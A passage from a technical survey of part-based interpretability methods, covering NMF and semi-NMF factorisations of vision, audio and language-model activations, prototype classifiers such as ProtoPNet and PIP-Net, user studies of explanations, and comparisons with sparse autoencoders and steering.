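In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit or part and nine contrasting images, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine. Across the experiments, people did better with parts than with units, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. ResNet-50 was easier to interpret than VGG16, but only when the comparison used parts.

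This test supports the earlier finding that people can recognise NMF parts, and it had far more participants than Zhang and colleagues had. But it did not repeat the comparisons with PCA and clustering, so it cannot confirm that NMF is the best way to find such parts. Like the earlier tests, it used images that strongly activate a part.

When choosing between two images, people can also use the contrasting images to rule out the wrong answer. Members of the same team measured this effect in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026). They repeated an earlier version of the test but replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. The comparison between neurons and parts controlled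 for a related problem, but a score in such a test is still hard to read as a measure of how well people understand a part. Participants in ICE's test could also reach the right answer by eliminating the other four parts.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* therefore used two tasks that were not multiple choice. Participants either clicked where they expected a feature to appear in a new image or described the feature in their own words. The analysis included 377 people, who saw features from six vision transformers. A sparse autoencoder had found these features, so the results apply to NMF only indirectly.

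On a scale where 50 is chance, people scored 86 at locating the features of a medium-sized transformer trained on labelled images. Their scores ranged from 71 to 80 for four newer foundation models of similar size, which learn from large collections of images for use in many tasks. People were most confident about the features of one of these models, DINOv2, although they located those features least accurately and agreed least on what they were. Explanations of Inception-V3's features could also seem clearer than they were.

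These transformers differ, so results from one network may not apply to another. Zhang and colleagues' test and the comparison with neurons both used convolutional networks, so neither can show whether people would recognise semi-NMF parts in a vision transformer.

Models with more local features also seemed easier to interpret. Colin and colleagues applied Hoyer's sparseness measure to the heat maps and found a rank correlation of 0.91 between how concentrated a model's features were and accuracy at locating them. This fits Lee and Seung's emphasis on small parts, but it is a correlation across only six models.

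### Predicting the classifier's answers

People can agree on what a part shows and still misunderstand the classifier. For example, they might all call a part "grass" when the network is responding to the blurred background that usually appears with grass. Zhang and colleagues justified their test by arguing that someone who can predict a model's output probably understands the model, but their participants matched images to parts instead of predicting the output. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) criticise such matching tasks because they cannot measure what users have learned about the model.

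*CRAFT* asked people to predict a classifier's output, using a procedure from an earlier study of heat maps. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers and explanations, then predicted its answers for seven new images. The new images had no explanations, so participants had to apply a rule they had learned. The usefulness score is their average accuracy divided by that of people who had trained without explanations, so a score above 1 means that the explanations helped.

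There were three tasks. In one, participants had to discover a bias in a classifier for huskies and wolves. Another used leaves, where an untrained person would struggle to see what distinguishes the classes. The third used the classifier's confusing mistakes on kit foxes and red foxes.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT, parts and their heat maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
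| CRAFT, parts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Best ordinary heat map | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

In the husky test, average accuracy rose from 62% without explanations to 94% with CRAFT, compared with 82% for Grad-CAM, the best of the ordinary heat maps. On the leaves, CRAFT's lead over the best heat-map method was only 1.1 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance with 32 people answering 21 questions each.

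No method helped on the foxes. People who had studied CRAFT's explanations were right 52% of the time, close to chance, compared with 60% for those without explanations. Fel, who also led the work on *CRAFT*, describes a similar pattern for ordinary heat maps in *Sparks of Explainability* (2024). They could reveal biases in simple settings but were ineffective in complex ones.

The comparison with ordinary heat maps is also less direct than it appears in the table. *CRAFT* lists new participants only for its own two versions and ACE, so the other scores probably come from the earlier study, whose participants were recruited at a different time. CRAFT's lead over ACE may not be due to NMF alone, because the two methods also differ in how they cut up the images and rank the parts.

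### Finding a hidden bias

Sixt and colleagues got a much worse result with the kind of display that ICE uses. They created images of two imaginary animals made of blocks, which differ in leg position. The animals' colour and the shape of their blocks also influenced the classifier, but the background and posture had no consistent effect. Participants watched training videos and then said whether each of these five attributes was relevant to the classifier. Of 240 people, 192 gave usable answers.

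One group saw only a grid of 50 images sorted by the classifier's score and answered 80.8% of the questions correctly. The second group saw concepts, each with five example images and highlighted regions, and answered about 32% correctly, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. The explanations therefore misled people. About 81% of the second group called the background relevant, and 68% called the colour irrelevant.

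Participants' comments suggest why. Many expected the highlighting to cover only the relevant feature, but it usually covered at least the whole animal. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so a highlighted region cannot show which one matters. The husky task was easier in this respect because its bias was in the background, which is separate from the animal.

The network's activations included negative values, so Sixt and colleagues used a factorisation without the non-negativity constraint and did not test NMF itself. The concepts they displayed also correlated only weakly with the class score (0.21 to 0.34). NMF might have found clearer parts, but colour and shape would be just as hard to tell apart in its heat maps. Example images that shared a colour but differed in shape could help.

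The experiment also shows the value of comparing an explanation with a simple baseline. *CRAFT*'s control group saw images with the classifier's answers, but Sixt and colleagues sorted their images by the classifier's score, which showed where its confidence was high and where it was low. None of these experiments has shown that NMF parts would outperform a grid of sorted images.

### Tests with text

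*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) applied the prediction task to text classifiers, using 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles. Participants first classified the texts on their own, then predicted the model's output. Unlike in *CRAFT*'s test, they could see an explanation while predicting. It showed how much each concept contributed to each class, so a person could often find the answer by checking which class had the larger contributions, without understanding the concepts. A high score would therefore be weaker evidence of understanding than the husky result.

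Participants in the 2026 experiments on neurons and vision transformers did not predict a classifier's answers either, so these experiments do not confirm *CRAFT*'s usefulness scores. Tests that require such predictions from people are slow and expensive, and *ConSim* (2025) replaces the participants with language models. However, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can bypass the explanations.

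## Classifiers trained to decide from parts

ICE, CRAFT and FACE extract parts from a trained classifier, so their parts can miss what determines its decisions. The alternative is to build a classifier whose score for each class is a sum over parts. Its final layer receives only the parts, so no residual outside them can affect the decision. The parts may still not mean what they seem to mean, and the design may reduce accuracy.

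### Matching patches to prototypes

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, a network that classifies a photograph by comparing its patches with patches of training photographs. They tested it mainly on 200 species of birds. The network stores ten vectors, called prototypes, for each species and uses them as follows:

1. Convolutional layers turn the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid, with an activation vector aᵢ at each position i.
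2. The network computes the squared distance d² = ‖aᵢ − pⱼ‖² between each prototype pⱼ and each of the 49 vectors. It converts this into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant.
3. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest similarity, sⱼ.
4. It multiplies each sⱼ by the prototype's weight for the class, vⱼ, and adds up the results:

logit = Σⱼ vⱼsⱼ

If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.69, a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.61 and a perfect match gives 9.21. In a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head had a similarity of 6.499 to a head prototype of its species, and its wing had a similarity of 4.392 to a wing prototype. With weights of 1, these two matches would add 10.891 to the logit. The user sees each matching patch next to the training patch that the prototype represents.

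Training has three stages. In the first, gradient descent adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes, while the weights linking prototypes to species stay fixed at 1 for a prototype's own species and −0.5 for every other. The objective penalises wrong answers and encourages at least one patch of each image to be close to a prototype of the right species and all its patches to be far from the prototypes of other species. The second stage replaces each prototype with the activation vector of the nearest training patch from its species, so the prototype can be shown as that image patch. The third stage trains only these weights and pushes those that link a prototype to other species towards zero, because Chen and colleagues wanted the network to rely less on reasoning of the form "this is species A because it does not look like species B".

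Replacing the prototypes changes the scores. Chen and colleagues proved that a correct prediction stays correct if the prototypes move only slightly and the two highest logits differ by at least 2 · 10 · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), where δ is between 0 and 1 and depends on how far the prototypes move. This gap is always more than 13.8, so the guarantee covers only very confident predictions.

ProtoPNet resembles NMF in that it mostly adds evidence rather than subtracting it. Its similarity scores are never negative, and few weights remain far below zero after the third stage of training. At a single position, however, it is closer to vector quantisation, because it compares the whole activation vector with one prototype at a time. For example, the prototype (½, ½, 0) is equally far from (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0), whereas NMF with the same vector as a part would give them coefficients of 2 and 0.

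ProtoPNet also drops the requirement to reconstruct the input. An earlier network by Li and colleagues had a decoder that turned its prototypes into images, but the images were unrealistic for natural photographs. Without reconstruction, the prototypes need to cover only what distinguishes one species from another, and the theorems about when NMF recovers the true parts do not apply.

ProtoPNet's effect on accuracy depended on which network supplied its convolutional layers. Compared with ordinary classifiers trained on the same cropped bird photographs, it was 1.5 and 2.9 percentage points more accurate with two VGG networks, and 0.3 to 3.5 points less accurate with two ResNets and two DenseNets. On 196 car models, the difference was at most 3 points. Adding the logits of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy on the birds to 84.8%, but an explanation then draws on 6,000 prototypes instead of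 2,000.

### Matches that people cannot see

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype networks, lists three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable: the final layer is a simple linear model, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees only the first two.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether patches that ProtoPNet scores as similar also look similar to people. In their first experiment, they altered images of correctly classified birds so that a prototype would match a different place in the image. They changed pixel values by at most 8 on a scale of 255, too little for a person to notice. In one example, the best match for a head prototype moved from the bird's head to its stomach and the similarity score rose, while the species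 prediction stayed correct.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tried to move each of the five best-matching prototypes in 200 photographs, and counted a photograph as a success if at least one moved. They succeeded for 99.5% of photographs with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34. Training the networks on deliberately altered images reduced the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but lowered accuracy on normal photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% for ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% for ResNet-34.

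Such noise does not occur by accident, but the second experiment is closer to ordinary use. Before training, Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression to all the photographs of 100 species and left the other 100 species alone. This could easily happen if the images came from two sources. The trained networks classified about 80–82% of test photographs correctly when theimbalance in compression was the same as in training, but only 45–50% when none of the photographs had extra compression. Roughly half of the test photographs were identical in both cases, so accuracy on the other half must have fallen by more than 60 percentage points.

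An ordinary classifier might well have learned the same shortcut, but ProtoPNet's explanation hid it. A user would have seen one bird's head matched to another and had no reason to suspect compression. Hoffmann and colleagues reduced the problem by compressing random training images of every species. This lowered accuracy on uncompressed photographs by at most 1.9 points compared with normally trained networks, but compression still changed the similarities somewhat.

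The highlighted location can mislead too. ProtoPNet enlarges its 7 × 7 map of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the highest 5% of values. But a late layer's activations depend on much more of the image than the box shows, so a match displayed on the wing may be partly due to the beak or the background. Covering everything outside the box and recomputing the similarity would show how much the match depends on the rest of the image.

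Even a correctly placed box does not show whether colour, shape or texture produced the match, and the same ambiguity confused participants in Sixt and colleagues' experiment. *This Looks Like That, Because … Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) measures how important different visual characteristics are for each match. These measurements revealed misleading prototype pictures and redundant prototypes.

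### PIP-Net and its successors

In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) trace the mismatch with human judgement to the assumption that images of the same class contain the same prototypes. In their clip-art example, a scene belongs to the first class if it contains a sun or a dog. A network with few prototypes can satisfy ProtoPNet's objective by giving suns and dogs nearly the same activations and representing both with one prototype.

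PIP-Net therefore learns its prototypes before it learns the classes. At each position, the network divides a total share of 1 among all prototypes. Training shows it two altered versions of the same photograph and minimises

−average of log(z′ · z″)

where z′ and z″ are the shares at the same patch in the two versions. This reaches zero only if both versions give the patch entirely to the same prototype. If both give it shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the inner product is 0.82 and the loss is 0.2. Using one prototype for every patch of every image would also give zero, so a second term penalises prototypes that do not appear in a batch of images.

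The network then learns the classes, while the prototypes continue to adapt. As in ProtoPNet, each prototype contributes its strongest match anywhere in the image, but the weights cannot be negative, so a prototype can support a class but never count against it. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), which includes a 768-prototype PIP-Net in its work on chest X-rays, writes the score as the same weighted sum with vⱼ ≥ 0. An image that matches no relevant prototype gets a score near zero for every class. When Nauta and colleagues set thresholds that accepted 95% of pet photographs, a PIP-Net trained on pets accepted 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs.

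They also measured purity, the share of a prototype's ten best-matching patches that contain the same labelled body part:

| Model | Accuracy on birds | Accuracy on cars | Prototypes for birds | Purity on birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 86.1% | 2,000 | 0.46 |
| PIP-Net with ResNet-50 | 82.0% | 86.5% | 731 | 0.65 |
| PIP-Net with ConvNeXt | 84.3% | 88.2% | 495 | 0.93 |

Much of the gain in purity came from ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, rather than from the new training method. The explanations were also far shorter. With ConvNeXt, an average of four prototypes supported the predicted species.

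The table has no ordinary classifier for comparison. On PartImageNet, a set of 158 more varied classes, PIP-Net reached 85% and an ordinary ConvNeXt 91%. Nauta and colleagues had not tuned PIP-Net for this dataset, so the 6-point gap might shrink with tuning. PIP-Net records whether a prototype is present but not how often, so it cannot separate classes that differ only in how many times a part occurs.

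A prototype with high purity keeps to one body part, but people may still not understand what it responds to. According to *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), users of PIP-Net often come across parts that are conceptually unclear. The paper proposes YoursProtoP, a version of PIP-Net that users can interactively align with their own ideas of the parts. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, presented by Zhu, Fan and colleagues in June 2025, argues that prototypes usually concentrate on redundant concepts. If five prototypes all match the same head, an additive score counts that head five times, and the explanation appears to contain five separate pieces of evidence.

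### Learning where the parts are

Each ProtoPNet prototype belongs to one species, so a sparrow's head and a gull's head are unrelated parts. *PDiscoNet* (2023) instead learns a small set of parts that all classes share, such as one that covers the head of every bird. It needs class labels but no part labels.

At each position of the grid, the network compares the activation vector with one learned vector per part and one for the background, and turns the results into shares that sum to 1. A part's shares across the grid form its map. The network averages the activations, weighted by this map, to get one vector for the part. The classifier receives only these part vectors.

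Because class labels alone would not make the maps resemble body parts, the training objective also rewards parts that are compact, differ from one another, appear in at least some images and move with the image when it shifts or rotates. During training, the network also leaves out whole parts at random, which keeps the classifier from relying on a single part.

*PDiscoNet* reports locating parts more accurately and consistently than earlier methods, with no loss of classification accuracy. Its maps followed the outlines of objects less closely than those of a method trained without labels on a very large dataset, so some background can enter a part's vector. A 2024 successor, PDiscoFormer, starts from a vision transformer trained without labels and no longer requires parts to be small and compact, so one part can cover both wings.

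Sharing parts between classes makes the explanation less specific. The map shows where the head is, but the classifier uses the whole vector for the head rather than a single number, so a user can learn that the head mattered but not what about it mattered.

### Parts with a position and an orientation

PDiscoNet's maps can follow a part as it moves, but they do not represent how an object's parts are arranged. Capsule autoencoders represent this arrangement, which addresses the problem with changes of viewpoint that Lee and Seung saw in NMF. Kosiorek and colleagues introduced the stacked version in 2019. In it, each part has a small image called a template, a number for whether the part is present, and a pose. The pose is a matrix that shifts, rotates, stretches or slants the template before the network draws it.

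A second level explains the poses of the parts through the poses of whole objects. For each object, the network learns fixed relations Rₖ between the object and its parts, so that

pose of part k = (pose of the object) · Rₖ

Suppose the relation places the mouth 4 pixels below the centre of a face. If the centre is 10 pixels from the top of the image, the mouth belongs at 14. If the face is twice as large and its centre is at 12, the mouth is also twice as large and belongs at 12 + 2 · 4 = 20. The relation is the same in both cases, and only the pose of the face has changed. The relations also supply some of the "syntax" that Lee and Seung found missing, because they specify one mouth in one place for each face.

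An encoder network estimates the presences and poses, and the model is trained to reconstruct both the image and the part poses accurately. The reconstruction treats overlapping parts as alternative explanations for each pixel's value rather than adding them together, which suits opaque objects better.

The network, trained without labels, learned objects that corresponded closely to the classes of handwritten digits but much less closely to those of photographed house numbers. The poses also cover only changes in the plane of the image. When a head turns to face away, it shows different surfaces that stretching or slanting the old templates cannot produce.

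### A graph of frozen NMF parts

In July 2026, Hossain, Amirli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heatmaps*, returned to NMF and used its parts as the input to a new classifier. The first stage finds between 6 and 16 parts in a fixed network's activations, much as CRAFT does, and then freezes them. For a new image, the method continues as follows:

1. It finds each patch's coefficients by non-negative least squares and sets those below a threshold to zero.
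2. For each part, it multiplies every patch's activation vector by the patch's coefficient and averages the results. A smooth function similar to ReLU turns this average into the part's "node".
3. A graph attention network, which lets each node draw on all the others in learned proportions, updates the nodes.
4. A linear layer classifies the average of the updated nodes.

The method was tested on three collections of skin photographs, where the task was to tell melanoma from harmless moles, and on ImageNet images of ambulances and recreational vehicles. The scores are areas under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier ranks a random image of one class above a random image of the other. Guessing gives 0.5.

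| Images | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, linear layer on parts | ResNet-50, graph of parts | MobileNetV2, ordinary | MobileNetV2, graph of parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 (skin) | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.923 | 0.912 | 0.892 |
| PH2 (skin) | 0.903 | 0.887 | 0.960 | 0.943 | 0.913 |
| Derm7pt (skin) | 0.828 | 0.810 | 0.868 | 0.901 | 0.830 |
| Two ImageNet classes | 0.980 | 0.971 | 0.983 | 0.980 | 0.956 |

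Hossain and colleagues emphasise the average gain of 3.7% over an ordinary ResNet-50, but the gain depends on the network. The graph lowered the AUC on all four datasets with MobileNetV2, and on two of the four with DenseNet-201. PH2 has only 200 photographs, about 30 of them for testing, and the ordinary ResNet-50's score there varied widely between runs. Hossain and colleagues also chose a patch size after comparing scores on the test images, which may have inflated the results.

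The linear-layer column is the most relevant to additive parts. Without the graph, deciding from the parts always reduced accuracy. The graph more than recovered the loss on ResNet-50, but its score is no longer a sum of separate contributions, because each node's effect depends on the others. The nodes also contain whole activation vectors, not just coefficients, so details that the NMF parts leave in the residual can still reach the classifier.

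Hossain and colleagues measure a part's importance by adding up the absolute derivatives of the class probability with respect to its node. They argue that this requires the graph, because a linear layer on the averaged nodes would give every part the same derivatives. It would, but the parts' contributions to the logit would still differ, as they do in ICE. Like Sobol indices, the measure doesn't show whether a part raises or lowers the class probability.

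Removing nodes in order of importance reduced the probability of the predicted class faster than removing them at random. On PH2, the area under the deletion curve was 0.742, compared with 0.899 for random order. The threshold left an average of only two of the ten parts active per PH2 photograph, so the explanations are short. Nobody tested the explanations with users, and the names in the published examples, such as "lesion-boundary-like", are descriptions added afterwards.

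Hossain and colleagues also compared factorisations of ResNet-50 activations on ImageNet. PCA reconstructed the activations slightly better than NMF, and k-means gave sparser and more stable results. NMF did not come first on any of the four measures, but they chose it as the best compromise.

### Explanations one can listen to

A highlighted region of a spectrogram, a picture of a sound's frequencies over time, means little to most people. *Listen to Interpret* (Parekh, Parekh and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces a method that explains a sound classifier's decision with sound. The method does not change the classifier, so it does not affect accuracy.

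Each row of A is the spectrogram at one moment, with one column per frequency. The values are logarithms of 1 plus the loudness, so they are never negative. NMF on the training sounds, with a penalty that favours few active parts, gives a fixed set of parts W, each a pattern of frequencies. A second network, the interpreter, computes the coefficients U from the outputs of the classifier's last three blocks of convolutional layers, rather than from the spectrogram as in ordinary NMF. A ReLU keeps the coefficients non-negative.

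To imitate the classifier, the interpreter takes a weighted average of each part's coefficients over time and passes the averages through a linear layer. Training minimises

(difference from the classifier's output) + α‖A − UW‖² + β · (sum of the coefficients)

so the coefficients have to describe the sound and predict the classifier's answer at the same time. The factorisation methods for images mostly handle these tasks separately.

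A part's relevance is its contribution to the interpreter's logit, divided by the largest absolute contribution. The method selects all parts whose relevance is above a threshold and extracts their sound. At each moment and frequency, a part receives the same share of the original spectrogram as it has of the reconstruction. If a part supplies 2 of a reconstructed value of 8, it receives a quarter of the original value. Because the shares sum to one, the method also distributes the residual among the parts, so a listener can hear sounds that none of the parts describes.

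Parekh and colleagues tested the method on ESC-50, a set of 2,000 recordings of 50 kinds of everyday sound, which the classifier labelled with 82.5% accuracy. The interpreter's first choice matched the classifier's answer on 65.7% of recordings, so about a third of the explanations came from a model that would have given a different answer. The classifier's answer was among the interpreter's top five on 88.2% of recordings. Using each part's maximum over time instead of a weighted average raised first-choice agreement to 73.3%, but that version did worse on SONYC-UST, a set of noisy street recordings from New York.

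They also removed the selected parts from the recordings and ran the classifier again. At the lowest threshold, which removes the most parts, the median drop in the class's probability was 0.113. Removing the same number of random parts had almost no effect (less than 0.0001). The selected parts matter more than random ones, but many random parts may be nearly silent in a given recording. Removing equally loud parts instead would be a stricter test.

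Fifteen people listened to explanations of street recordings and rated how well each corresponded to the sound of the predicted class. For music, dogs and alert signals, they preferred the method to SLIME, which selects segments of time or frequency, though the evidence for alert signals was weak. They preferred SLIME for machinery impacts and had no clear preference for the other classes. Because they rated only the match to the class, a program that isolated the barking would have scored well even if the classifier had relied on something else.

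Parekh, Parekh and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Interpretability in Audio Classification Networks with Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, removed the disagreement between interpreter and classifier by letting the interpreter make the decision. The class score is therefore a weighted sum of the parts' average coefficients. The convolutional layers and the interpreter train together, while the NMF parts stay fixed. They claim the best accuracy among interpretable audio classifiers, but this does not show how much accuracy the design loses compared with an ordinary classifier.

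## Semi-non-negative factorisation of language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one by a vector. Most current models are transformers, whose layers contain two kinds of block. An attention block gives each token information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block then processes each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the token's vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, which is unrelated to the residual A − UW.

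An MLP block first computes a vector of activations a, one for each of its neurons, and then outputs

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … = aV

Here vⱼ, the j-th row of V, holds the fixed output weights of neuron j. Most language models do not compute the neurons' activations with a ReLU. OpenAI's GPT-2 uses a smooth function that dips slightly below zero. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma multiply the output of such a function by a second number, which can be positive or negative. Some activations are therefore negative, which rules out plain NMF but not semi-NMF.

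### Forerunners

In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) had already combined non-negative coefficients with parts whose entries could be positive or negative. They factorised the outputs of all 12 layers of BERT, not the activations of its MLP neurons. They used one set of parts for all the layers, because each layer's output still contains what the earlier layers added. A penalty kept most coefficients at zero.

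One part responded to the word "left". In the lowest layer, its highest coefficients belonged to several senses of the word, such as the left hand and the family someone left behind. By layer 4, they all belonged to the verb for departing. A classifier using only the coefficient at that layer separated the verb from other uses with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.5%. A version of BERT trained to label parts of speech scored 96.3%. However, Yun and colleagues fitted their classifier to labelled uses of "left" alone, while the BERT model had learned to label words in general.

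COCKATIEL (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) applied NMF to text classifiers and ranked the resulting concepts by importance to the classifier. Some of the same researchers had developed CRAFT. Neither project broke a language model's MLP activations into groups of neurons.

### From sentences to named parts

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, did this for GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Their method has five steps:

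1. GPT-4o-mini writes ten sentences for each of 20 concepts. The concepts come from Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of neural networks.
2. The program runs the 200 sentences through the model and records the MLP activations at one layer. Each token supplies one row of A.
3. Semi-NMF factorises A into 100 to 400 parts, using the updates of Ding and colleagues. At each step, the program keeps the largest 1% of each part's entries, by absolute value, and sets the rest to zero. (For GPT-2 Small, which has fewer neurons, it keeps 5%.)
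4. Multiplying a part w by the output weights gives wV, the vector that one unit of the part adds to the residual stream.
5. GPT-4o-mini reads the passages around the tokens with the largest coefficients for a part and describes what they have in common.

The fourth step works because the block's output is linear in its activations. If a token has coefficients u₁, u₂, … and a residual r, then

aV = u₁(w₁V) + u₂(w₂V) + … + rV

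This split is exact, like ICE's split of a logit, but the result passes through further nonlinear layers instead of directly giving a score. A part can still subtract from the residual stream. If three neurons have output weights (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3), the part (2, 0, −1) adds 2 · (1, 0) − (0, 3) = (2, −3) to the stream.

Gillis and Kumar argued that semi-NMF of non-negative data needs an extra requirement to be meaningful, and the 1% rule supplies one for this mixed-sign data. In Llama-3.1-8B, it limits each part to about 143 of the block's 14,336 neurons, few enough to list. However, zeroing the smaller entries can increase the error, so the updates no longer guarantee that it never rises.

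In Llama, one part had its highest coefficients on forms of the word "resonate". Another responded to passages about enacting or establishing something, such as curfews and coherent codes, and a third to records of the past, such as stone carvings and old texts.

The starting values had little effect on how well the parts scored in the tests that follow, though on Llama the factorisation took an average of 1,484 rounds to converge when started from k-means and 3,325 when started from random values. As with CRAFT's repeated runs, similar scores do not show that the runs found the same parts.

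### What a sparse autoencoder computes

The main rival to this method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. It encodes a vector a as a list of feature activations z, then decodes the list into a reconstruction â:

z = ReLU(aE + b) and â = zD + c

Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the constants b and c. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the usual objective, which is to minimise the average of

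‖a − â‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The product zD has the same form as semi-NMF, since the coefficients in z are non-negative and the entries of D can have either sign. An SAE normally has many more features than the vector a has entries, whereas semi-NMF has been applied with a few hundred parts for thousands of neurons.

The penalty λ keeps most features inactive. Suppose an SAE has features in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), all of length about one. It can rebuild the vector (1, 1) from one unit of each of the first two, at a penalty of 2λ, or from 1.41 units of the diagonal feature, at a penalty of 1.41λ, so the penalty favours the single feature. TopK SAEs have no such penalty and keep only the k largest activations.

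The large number of features is a response to superposition, which Colin and colleagues tested by comparing parts with single neurons. Sparsity does not solve every identification problem, though. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two true features always occur together, a method that only reconstructs activations cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions. Semi-NMF has the same limitation, which is also why NMF could not isolate Swimmer's torso.

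Shafran and colleagues compared semi-NMF with two sets of SAEs. The first set, Llama Scope and Gemma Scope, consists of large public SAEs trained on the outputs of MLP blocks. They trained the second set themselves, on the same 200 sentences as semi-NMF and with the same number of features. They tried 252 SAEs in search of good settings, but weak sparsity penalties left features active too often and strong ones left many permanently inactive. They acknowledge that the small dataset made training unstable, so the second comparison puts SAEs at a disadvantage even though it matches the data and number of features.

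### Detecting a concept

The detection test asks whether a part responds to new sentences that fit its description. GPT-4o-mini writes five sentences that express the concept and five neutral ones. The program measures the cosine similarity between the part and the activations of every token, keeps the highest value in each sentence and averages these values over each group of five. The score is

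log(average for concept sentences / average for neutral sentences)

A score of zero means the part responds equally to both groups, and 0.69 means it responds twice as strongly to the concept.

Across the tested layers and models, more than 75% of the parts had positive scores. With 100 parts, semi-NMF roughly matched or outperformed the public SAEs, and it outperformed the SAEs trained on the same sentences. Using more parts usually raised the scores, but lowered them at layer 12 of Gemma.

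A part gets a positive score if it responds even slightly more to the concept sentences, so the average scores are more informative. In Llama the average was 2.99 in the first layer, which corresponds to a ratio of about 20, but 0.81 at layer 12 and only 0.48 in the last layer, a ratio of about 1.6. The score also doesn't measure how strongly a part responds, because it depends only on the ratio, so similarities of 0.02 and 0.001 give the same score as 0.6 and 0.03.

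Shafran and colleagues wrote new descriptions for semi-NMF and for their own SAEs, but took those for the public SAEs from Neuronpedia. Vague descriptions produce poor test sentences, so some of the difference between methods may come from how the descriptions were worded.

### Steering the model's text

Detection shows only that a part is active when a concept appears. To test whether the part also affects the model's output, Shafran and colleagues amplified one part at a time while the models continued the prompt "I think that". They used seven strengths, each set to change the model's next-token probabilities by a chosen KL divergence, and repeated each in the opposite direction in case the part suppressed its concept. With eight continuations per setting, this gave 112 texts per part.

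GPT-4o-mini rated the texts from 0 to 2 on how strongly they expressed the concept and on how fluent they were. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, so it is low if either rating is low. A text that expresses the concept strongly but is unreadable, with ratings of 2 and 0, scores 0, while a text rated 1 on both scores 1.

The test compared semi-NMF with the SAEs and with difference-in-means, which needs labelled examples. Difference-in-means takes the average vector for 72 sentences that express a concept and subtracts the average for 72 neutral ones. Semi-NMF scored higher than both sets of SAEs in every tested layer of Llama and Gemma, and it often matched or beat difference-in-means.

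The absolute scores were modest. On a scale that goes up to 2, semi-NMF's average on Llama was 0.10 in the first layer, rose to 0.45 at layer 23 and fell to 0.31 in the last. In the first layer, the steered texts often expressed the concept but lost their fluency. Keeping fewer neurons helped. At layer 23, the average was 0.45 with 1% of each part's entries, 0.41 with 5% and 0.34 with 10%. The detection scores, by contrast, were slightly higher at 10% than at 1% in four of six layers.

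The test scored each part by its best result over the seven strengths and two directions. Taking the best of 14 noisy results inflates the scores for every method. Counting both directions also raises a problem specific to semi-NMF, in which a token can contain a part only in a positive amount. If the model expresses a concept only when the part is subtracted, the test counts this as a success, but the result does not support reading the part as something the model adds to express that concept.

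In later layers, the test's target also came from the part itself. Shafran and colleagues multiplied the part's output vector by the weights that turn the last layer's vectors into logits, and GPT-4o-mini described the tokens whose logits this raised or lowered most. Testing whether the part leads the model to write about those tokens is therefore partly circular. They used such descriptions for all methods, so the circularity may affect the ranking less than the scores. However, the 100 public SAE features were a random sample, while semi-NMF's parts came from sentences written to exhibit 20 nameable concepts, so their themes may be easier to express.

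Using a language model as the judge adds some uncertainty. GPT-4o-mini's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.8 with human ratings on 50 of the rated examples, which supports the ratings. However, this check did not cover the descriptions and test sentences, which GPT-4o-mini also wrote.

### Neurons shared by the days of the week

Shafran and colleagues also looked at how the parts relate. They factorised activations from 200 sentences about units of time into 400 parts, expressed those parts as sums of 200 broader ones, and repeated the step with 100 and then 50. In GPT-2 Small, parts for single days merged into broader ones, such as one for the weekend, and eventually into one for days of the week.

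The parts for the seven days had many of their strongest neurons in common. Saturday and Sunday shared additional neurons with each other, and each day also had some of its own. To test what these groups do, the researchers amplified them separately in GPT-2 Large, again after "I think that", and recorded how the logits of the seven day names changed:

| Neurons amplified | Change for that day | Change for the other days |
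|---|---|---|
| Monday only | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday only | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday only | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday only | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |

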